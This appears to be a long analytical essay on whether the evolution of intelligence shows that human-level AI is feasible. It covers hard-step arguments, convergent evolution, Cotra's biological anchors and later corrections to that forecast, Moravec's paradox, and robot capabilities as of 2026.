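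The origin of *Homo sapiens* is the candidate hard step that should worry engineers. One of Carter's original hard steps was a final breakthrough in the brain, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) names symbolic language as a bottleneck. The timing leaves room for one such step, but probably not for more. If there were seven hard steps and the last of them produced us, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Even one hard step would undermine the inference that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did, if engineers have to repeat that step. But if the step was language, they have a shortcut, since they can train machines on what people have already written.

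The formula doesn't account for some kinds of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually with a design that can't develop into human-level intelligence. Once animals with the poor design fill every niche, they keep a better one from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where it did evolve, the timing would look the same as on Earth.

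Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They accept that the evidence seems to support Carter. Each of the five candidates apparently happened only once, whereas eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, and the gaps between the candidates are fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years. But the early Earth could not support humans or some of the forms of life that had to come before them. If each transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, slow geological change explains why humans took so long to evolve, and we need not suppose that our ancestors were lucky. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

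Even a mixture of the two explanations helps, because the more of the delay geology explains, the fewer hard steps fit the timing. Suppose the environment prevented any hard step for 3 billion years. That leaves 2.5 billion habitable years for hard steps, of which 1.4 billion had passed when we arrived. With seven hard steps, less than 2% of successes would come this early, compared with 21% if hard steps had been possible throughout.

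### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that we will find large brains among our own ancestors, but not that we will find them in octopuses. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, is therefore the best biological evidence that parts of intelligence are not hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom report that octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and that they remember, signal to one another and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated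 from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. Moravec tells of elephants that were given bells to stop them raiding banana plantations at night and learned to stuff the bells with mud.

These cases make it unlikely that animals with simple nervous systems needed extraordinary luck to evolve memory, flexible learning or tool use. They don't show the same for human intelligence. Moravec was inclined to think that they did, and suggested that modern humans were perhaps not the most intelligent animals on the planet. He wondered about battles of wits between sperm whales and giant squid. McCarthy called this speculation "far out" and thought people probably were the most intelligent animals.

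If they are, no second species has reached our level, which might suggest that the last stretch is hard. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and helped drive many species extinct, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, our closest relatives. A civilisation would then usually be alone on its planet even if the last stretch was easy.

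A more serious worry is that clever animals may think in ways that can't be extended. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but enlarging one can't turn it into a scientist. If a crow's brain is like that, Betty's hook is no evidence about human intelligence. The luck may also have come earlier. Eyes evolved many times, but all animals with eyes use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, the worm-like ancestor of people and octopuses may have had an unusually good kind of nerve cell, and all its clever descendants would have benefited from that one accident.

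Biologists used to disagree about whether intelligence evolved separately in birds and mammals. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that circuits in bird brains resemble those in the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles reasoning. He concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the corresponding regions grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

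Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 largely support separate evolution. Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked brain cells in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked similar, but they had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions. Bastienne Zaremba's team compared the brains of birds, lizards and mice and found similar circuits made from different types of neuron. The third study, by Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, found stretches of DNA that help control the development of these regions in chickens, mice and people alike.

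So birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately but with some of the same inherited tools. This strengthens the case that complex vertebrate brains were not a fluke, though the shared tools may have been. Evolution also built similar circuits from different cells, which is mildly encouraging for engineers. According to the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, a crow's brain, which weighs about ten grams, can do much the same things as a chimpanzee's 400-gram brain, so a large brain may not be necessary. But all these brains are made of neurons, so they don't show that intelligence can be built in silicon.

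### When evolution doesn't favour brains

The fossil record also suggests that intelligence barely increased for long periods. By some estimates from fossil skulls, the largest brains relative to body size hardly grew throughout the age of the dinosaurs. Growth resumed after an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago and killed all the dinosaurs except the birds. If dinosaurs had been preventing other animals from evolving greater intelligence, then people, elephants and perhaps crows all owe their intelligence to the same asteroid. They would then be much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a selection effect could explain the asteroid. Octopuses might still count as a separate case, but their soft bodies leave almost no record of how their brains grew.

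This is a good reason to think that intelligence may be rare among planets, but a much weaker reason to think it is hard to build. If large brains were rare because dinosaurs occupied the niches where such brains would have been useful, the obstacle was competition, and an engineer can keep working on a design that has no niche yet.

Klotz (2026) asks in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* whether general intelligence is an advantage in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. Birds with larger brains for their size are less likely to die in a given period, but mammal species with larger brains are more likely to face extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses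 about 20% of its resting energy. Klotz also finds that small bodies and a varied diet helped animals survive the mass extinctions, but finds no sign that cleverness did.

Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because humans are a single species and horseshoe crabs are a group of species. Primates have existed for more than 55 million years, and mammals for far longer. But Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that human intelligence is good for survival. That is a problem for Moravec's belief that competition will always reward more intelligent machines.

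It is less of a problem for the claim that people can build such machines, and Klotz's evidence may even support that claim. If the drawbacks of large brains often outweigh the benefits, natural selection for better brains was rarely strong. That would partly explain why human intelligence took so long to evolve, and a company that selects directly for intelligence and can afford the electricity should do better. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point when they list the ways in which evolution was an inefficient search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems.

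### Feasible, but when and how?

How much confidence the evidence justifies depends partly on the unresolved dispute about self-sampling and self-indication. Under self-indication, intelligence almost certainly isn't extremely hard to evolve. Under self-sampling, the evidence moderately supports the same conclusion, at least for the evolution of clever animals from simple nervous systems, though one hard step may still separate those animals from us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it. That seems right, but it justifies much less confidence than Moravec drew from the same animals.

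For many abilities, evidence from engineering now matters more than evidence from evolution. Shulman's slides distinguish between how hard the problems of AI are and how good people are at solving them. When Moravec wrote, people had solved so few of these problems that evolution was the main reason for hope. A machine that proves an open conjecture is better evidence that machines can do mathematics than the intelligence of octopuses is. The evolutionary argument is still useful for abilities that machines lack, such as all-round physical skill, because animals show that those abilities are possible.

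The evolutionary argument has never provided a date for human-level AI. Moravec based his dates on computing power, and he moved them by half a century even though the evidence from octopuses had not changed. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He based this estimate on the slow progress of AI software, not on evolution.

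The argument also doesn't favour a particular method. Chalmers mentions copying a brain neuron by neuron, evolving programs, training them on examples and writing them by hand, and he doubts only the last. Similarly, the first successful aeroplanes had fixed wings and propellers, and nobody could have learned about propellers from watching birds. Only one version of the evolutionary argument includes a method, which is to rerun evolution on a computer. Whether that is practical depends on how much computation it would take.

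## Can evolution's computation date machine intelligence?

Rerunning evolution on a computer would take enormous computing power but little insight into how minds work. If somebody could calculate how much power, they could use the trend in hardware to estimate when a rerun would become affordable. That would give a latest date for human-level AI, because engineers would probably have found a cheaper way by then. Several people have attempted the calculation, but their answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

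### Counting trials and counting neurons

Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that natural selection had produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. He thought engineers could manage the remaining trial and error, since they had already repeated much of evolution's progress.

In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom cite, the computer scientist Eric Baum gave a far larger number, very roughly estimating that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. He was arguing that natural selection could not have found humans by trying every possible genome. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would not cover every sequence of 70 DNA letters, and the human genome has about three billion letters.

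The two estimates differ so much because it isn't clear what counts as a trial. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, ten times Moravec's limit for the whole of history, so he can't have been counting every animal. Counting creatures is also a poor way to measure computation. A bacterium that divides and an elephant that spends years raising a calf each count as one trial, but simulating the elephant would take vastly more computation.

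Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons. They gave each of the 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. To rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate them a billion times faster than they really work, which is like simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The total then depends on how much detail each neuron needs:

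| Detail of the simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to rerun a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many parts | About 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. It would be right only if each neuron needed just one operation every 17 minutes.

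The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of Moore's Law would not provide enough computing power. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate a supercomputer would reach 10³¹ FLOP/s in almost exactly a century, but 10³⁴ would take 120 years. All the world's AI chips together, at roughly 10²² FLOP/s, would need about a trillion years to finish the version that requires the least computation.

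### What an engineer could skip

Engineers would not need to repeat all of evolution's work. They could skip the early steps that electricity makes unnecessary, avoid producing mutations that are always fatal, keep simulated creatures alive long enough to benefit from learning, and give them gradually harder tests of intelligence. A short test might replace the simulation of a whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom didn't know whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. Starting from 10³⁴ FLOP/s and using their growth rate for computers, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude would make the rerun possible in about 2099, and a saving of 10 in about 2066. With a saving of 25, a supercomputer of the 1980s could have done it in a year. These dates are too far apart for the method to date machine intelligence.

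The total could also be higher. The estimate covers nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings in which animals use them, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but if intelligence did require a world accurate down to its microscopic physics, the computation would be infeasible. The estimate also assumes that evolution on one planet is normally enough to produce intelligence, which is hard to know because of selection effects.

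So evolution's computation isn't a dependable upper limit either. To rely on it, we would need to know that the simulated world could be simple and that our ancestors were not extraordinarily lucky.

### Six anchors and a median of 2050

The best-known attempt to date machine intelligence using biology is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made six estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and only one of them used evolution's total computation. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for the training.

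Each estimate started from a biological anchor, a quantity in biology that might indicate how much computation AI needs:

- **Lifetime** (5% of the weight): the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently.
- **Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon** (65% between them, including 30% for medium): the computation needed to train a network that runs about as fast as a brain.
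- **Genome** (10%): the computation needed to train a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion.
- **Evolution** (10%): the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of animal life, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, the remaining 10% went to the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

Some later estimates of evolution's computation are as high as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which is 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Simulating neurons at the highest level of detail they consider would raise the total to about 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

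The neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, and Cotra built them up in four steps:

1. She assumed that the model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient.
2. From the proportions of existing networks, she estimated that a model running at this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is slightly fewer than the connections in a human brain.
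3. Larger networks need more training examples. She took the relationship between size and number of examples from experiments on smaller networks.
4. She multiplied by the horizon, which is how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. When a model predicts the next word of a text, it finds out at once. A customer-service call might take a few minutes. Some human abilities may have evolved because they paid off over years, and a model might need examples just as long to learn them.

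Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so her median estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, that is between 30 million and 300 trillion years, compared with about twenty years for a child growing up.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took only about 10²³ FLOP to train. Three trends would close the gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that companies would spend more on their largest training runs, and that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

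Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model had given roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the median at 2052 and the chance by 2100 at almost 80%. When Cotra posted the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

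### Why biology might tell us nothing about the date

Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable to predict that human-level AI will arrive eventually. Brains show that it is possible, people keep working on it, and what they learn accumulates. The computing power required should therefore fall while the amount available rises, until at some point there is enough.

To date machine intelligence, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power will be available in each future year, how much people will know by then about building minds, and how much computing power the task requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a usable graph only for the first. Biology provides a single data point for the third, the computing power required with no knowledge of how to build minds, but this doesn't show how quickly the requirement falls as knowledge grows.

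He also draws an analogy with energy: a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use electricity in very different ways. He argues that they must use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand less about how brains compute. For example, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a brain does in half a second takes perhaps a hundred steps in a row, with billions of cells working in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in a row, and for some tasks working sequentially requires far fewer operations in total.

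Computation is more closely connected with intelligence than electricity is. Within a given family of neural networks, more training computation reliably produces better performance, and researchers have measured how much better. But these measurements only compare networks with each other, so they don't show where a brain belongs on the same scale, which the anchors depend on.

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that an estimate of the computation needed for AI will probably be too high, and the forecast date too late, if it is based on today's best method. People looking for more efficient methods will find them, and they rarely forget the ones they have. In 2006 he dismissed someone's estimate of about 10⁴³ operations for the whole of evolution as ridiculously large. He did not foresee that researchers would train neural networks by making small corrections after each error, but he was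 confident they would find a method that needed less computation than evolution.

Cotra had included algorithmic progress for this reason. Yudkowsky replied that a steady rate of improvement can't represent a change of method. He applied a twofold improvement every two to three years to the history of Go. It implied, absurdly in his view, that the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power.

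The test shows a problem with Cotra's rate, but not necessarily with using a rate. If methods had improved threefold every year, ten years of progress would have compounded to a factor of about 59,000, and the claim about Go would be much harder to dismiss.

He also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away when Cotra wrote. Charles Platt, who later wrote the magazine profile of Moravec, had joked that forecasts always put AI thirty years in the future. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered that resembling earlier forecasts does little to undermine this one, and described the model as a tool for thinking about dates, not a complete forecast. Karnofsky is right that the thirty-year pattern doesn't show which step of the model is wrong.

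David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, found a step in Cotra's forecast that might explain such a pattern. Cotra judged how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons have nothing to do with AI, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet at her own rate of algorithmic progress, twenty years should cut the computation required by a factor of about 250. A forecaster who used the same comparisons in every decade would start from the same requirement each time and keep pushing the date back.

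### A few inputs that mattered most

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that all this detail hid how much the result depended on a few assumptions. If Moore's Law continues indefinitely, somebody will eventually have enough computing power for AI by any method, even simulating the whole evolution of animals. On this view, the model's result mostly followed from its assumption about hardware.

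That goes too far, because the model also estimates how long the wait will be. But nostalgebraist noticed, almost in passing, that Cotra had based algorithmic progress largely on one paper about programs that label images. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other main input. Nostalgebraist welcomed her honesty but thought she had "spent time on the wrong things".

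In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra's model let the required computation vary over many orders of magnitude but used a single number for each growth rate, as if future prices, spending and algorithms were known. The range of dates was therefore too narrow. Barnett also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic, which would make the date too early. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research agreed that the model was overconfident, but correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

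### What had gone wrong by 2026

By February 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traced the error to the growth rates, using John Crox's 2025 review of a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson had published that successor in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective computing power is the raw amount used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Crox, using data and projections from Epoch AI, estimated 10.7-fold growth. Raw computing power grew 3.6-fold a year (the same number by coincidence), and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, compared with about 1.3 times in the forecast. Over six years, the difference between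 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the error, if we compare the growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra's rate is based on a paper that retrained six image-labelling networks developed between 2012 and 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI.

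Cotra's reasoning was sensible, but her adjustment went the wrong way. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and fast on hard ones. Even without the adjustment, the paper's estimate would have been growth of only about 1.7-fold a year, far below 3.0, so the choice of task contributed to the error as well as her caution.

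With Crox's new rates, Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting so few inputs would have produced such a useful forecast in 2020. The correction shows that some parts of the model were more wrong than others. But Crox had five more years of data, and 2030 has not arrived, so the result doesn't yet show that the corrected model works.

Alexander also defends the anchors. He says that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. He admits that this may have been luck.

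Luck seems the better explanation. Averaging works when each estimate is a rough measurement of the same thing. If five numbers multiplied together are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of only about five, because some of the errors cancel. But most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny worms called nematodes, and all other animals add a negligible amount. Nearly all of those worms lived in lineages that didn't lead to people, so it is hard to see why their nervous activity should measure how difficult it is to design a mind. Averaging a meaningless high number with a meaningless low one doesn't make the result trustworthy, even if the two happen to balance.

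Alexander also disagrees with Yudkowsky's defenders about whether a new method has appeared. Since 2024, leading models have used extra computation to reason before they answer. Alexander treats this as a kink in an otherwise smooth record, and credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because current methods worked quickly or because people found better ones. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that reasoning models are the kind of change he had in mind. A forecast based on training computation leaves out computation used after training, and GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training computation than between earlier versions. But long reasoning gets expensive, and it supplements large training runs rather than replacing them. Reasoning models therefore look like a partial success for Yudkowsky's prediction.

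### How much the animals contributed

A simple calculation separates the effect of the biology from the effect of the growth rates. Suppose effective computing power started at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant rate:

| Training computation required with 2020 methods | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP (lowest neural-network median) | 2034 | 2028 |
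| 10³⁵ FLOP (near the middle of the range) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP (highest neural-network median) | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected spending growth to slow. The later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early for the same reason.

At the faster rate, a requirement ten billion times larger delays the date by only nine years. Using the right growth rate makes the date in the evolution row fifteen years earlier. The biological quantities therefore affected the date less than the growth rate, which Cotra took mainly from one paper.

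The biological anchors were useful for suggesting that the requirement lies between 10³¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP rather than at, say, 10⁶⁰. If Yudkowsky is right that brains and machines use computation too differently to compare, the anchors gave no good reason to believe even that. The lifetime anchor offers a partial test. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in thirty years, even before counting better algorithms, and did not produce human-level AI. Matching the computation in a human upbringing was therefore not enough.

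AI models now provide better evidence. At 10.7-fold growth, the largest training runs of late 2026 would be equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is still below the lowest neural-network median. The computation required was not astronomically large, at least for the mathematics and programming that models of this generation already do. Forecasters can start from those results and measure how they improve with more computation, without having to estimate how much computation evolution used.

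## Do machines gain abilities in the order evolution did?

Trends in computing suggest roughly when machines might match people, but not which abilities they will gain first. Moravec drew two opposing answers to that question from evolution.

### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox, the claim that reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, the reverse of how they seem to people. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out the cats in a photograph as well as people can until the 2010s.

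Moravec explained both this and the clumsiness of early robots by pointing out that natural selection has had far longer to refine sight and movement than abstract thought. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older, mostly unconscious skills. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract thought seems difficult because our species has had little time to get good at it.

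If that is right, machines should catch up with people first at algebra and chess, and last at sight, balance and grip. The longer natural selection has worked on an ability, the better people are at it, and the more engineers must do to build a machine that matches them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument about chess, saying that the champion Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant beside other people, but that people in general are bad at chess and playing far better than any of them is not a difficult computation.

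*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) suggests measuring how far natural selection has refined a skill by how much people vary in it. Old skills, such as picking up a cup, should vary little from person to person, while newer ones, such as calculus, should vary a lot. The index therefore treats wide variation as a sign that a task will be easy for AI. But people also vary because they have practised different things, so the wide variation in violin playing doesn't mean it would be easy for a robot. The index also includes how much training data exists for each task, which may matter more than evolution does.

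The age of an ability can't be the whole explanation. As the Epoch AI article points out, communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

### Why reasoning comes last in Moravec's robots

Moravec's timetable for robots has the opposite order. His machines reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and reason like people only in the final stage, after 2030.

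The two orders are compatible if they are about different kinds of reasoning. In the 1970s, a program called STRIPS could already work out how to rearrange a set of blocks if someone gave it a tidy description of them. Moravec put reasoning about a real kitchen last, because he thought a robot would first have to see and handle the kitchen well enough to supply the facts that such reasoning needs.

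That turned out to be wrong, because language models learned a great deal about kitchens from text without first becoming as capable as a lizard. In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a robot's job into steps. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, such a model could tell that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute. But it could not move the robot's arm. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved to be the harder problem.

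Physical skills have followed Moravec's timetable more closely. Robots now run very well but handle objects badly, and animals were running long before any primate had hands. This doesn't fit Moravec's paradox, which implies that running should be harder to build because it is older. Sight doesn't fit the paradox either. It is hundreds of millions of years older than mathematics, but computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, more than a decade before they began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. So neither the timetable nor the paradox describes the order in which machines have gained abilities.

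### The tasks nobody mentions

Narayanan has a more basic objection, which is that nobody ever tested the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he explains that a test would need a sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible groups:

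| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Chess; searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, but few people write about them. Tasks that are hard for both also get little attention, because there is almost no progress to report. Football is interesting as a task for machines because people show that it can be done, and web search is interesting because it is very useful.

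Suppose, for example, that each of the four groups contains 100 tasks. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for machines and half are hard, so how easy a task is for people doesn't predict how easy it is for machines. But suppose researchers discuss every task in the two interesting groups and only five in each of the others. Of the 105 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 100 are hard for machines, so they would see a paradox even though there is no pattern in the full set of tasks.

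An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly argues that the two rankings of difficulty have little to do with each other, rather than being opposites. Erdil also describes the correlation between them as weak at best.

One recent study comes close to the test that Narayanan wants, though only for a narrow set of tasks. *CogToM* (2026) examined language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. The researchers estimated how easy each task was for people by measuring how often two experts agreed on the answers, then compared this with the models' average accuracy. The two figures were close on most tasks, so what was easy for people was usually easy for the models. But on one group of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models scored between 30% and 80%, with the lowest scores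 on tasks about perception. *CogToM* cites Moravec's paradox to explain this group. If difficulty were generally reversed, though, most of the tasks would show the same gap.

Narayanan's criticism refutes the paradox as a general rule for forecasting, but not Moravec's more modest point that people underestimate how much work goes into seeing and moving. That point still helps in judging robot demonstrations, because a backflip impresses people more than picking up a can of drink, even though picking up the can may be harder.

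Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved it in 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning existed when Moravec published his book. Anyone who used the paradox in 2011 to argue that machine vision was far off would have been wrong within two years, and the same could happen with robot hands.

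### What AI's proofs say about reasoning

Narayanan disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Programs like STRIPS work only where someone can write down all the rules, as in chess, and fail in messier settings that require common sense. He calls the kind of reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved". He also suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that learning it requires what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years.

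The mathematics that AI has since proved counts against the second suggestion. Language models have no bodies and did not learn to find food or avoid predators before they learned algebra. Narayanan could reply that they learned from the writing of people who had done these things, which contains much of what those people knew. That is true, but it means a machine can get from text what evolution had to build from experience.

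The proofs are weaker evidence against Narayanan's claim about open-ended reasoning. Finding a proof is open-ended in that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, but software can check every step of a finished proof. A model can therefore try a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. No such checker exists for a lawyer's argument, and Narayanan suggests that this may be what limits AI in law. The failure of AI-written research papers to satisfy expert reviewers is consistent with this explanation.

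*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's November 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar split. The model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. Moravec might have claimed this as support, since understanding what somebody wants is a much older skill than mathematics. But the reviewer had thought models were past this problem, which suggests a fault in how OpenAI trained this one.

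Narayanan is therefore right that AI has not mastered every kind of reasoning, but his claim that it reasons well only in narrow domains like chess no longer holds. Moravec's view that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" looks doubtful too. Building machines that could do original mathematics took another thirty-five years and vastly more computing power than he had in 1988.

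### What robots could do in 2026

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a Google DeepMind model that turns instructions and camera images into movements. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that it controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car required. They succeeded 96% of the time and could correct mistakes without human help.

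That is still one failure in every 25 attempts. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that simpler robots already picking items in warehouses are over 99% reliable, which would mean fewer than one failure in 100. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. His colleague Carolina Parada said that developers have to choose between high accuracy in specific situations and a wide range of tasks.

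DeepMind's July results for the previous model show how uneven that range was. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in, probably because a bulb already in its socket doesn't need lining up. The robot tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. DeepMind says the new model succeeds 30% to 100% more often, depending on the task. Even if the new model doubled the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb, the robot would still fail 28% of the time.

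Robots do worse on tasks they haven't been trained for. The startup Physical Intelligence reported signs that its model π0.7 could combine separately learned skills to do new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a robot using the model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, supposedly without training for that task. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data, which may explain the result.

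The company has better evidence for tasks it did train on. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 challenges, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as making a peanut butter sandwich. Understanding AI (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. But its robots succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the researchers guided it through the job successfully 176 times. In January 2026 Holson published harder challenges, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, nobody seemed to have announced solving any of them.

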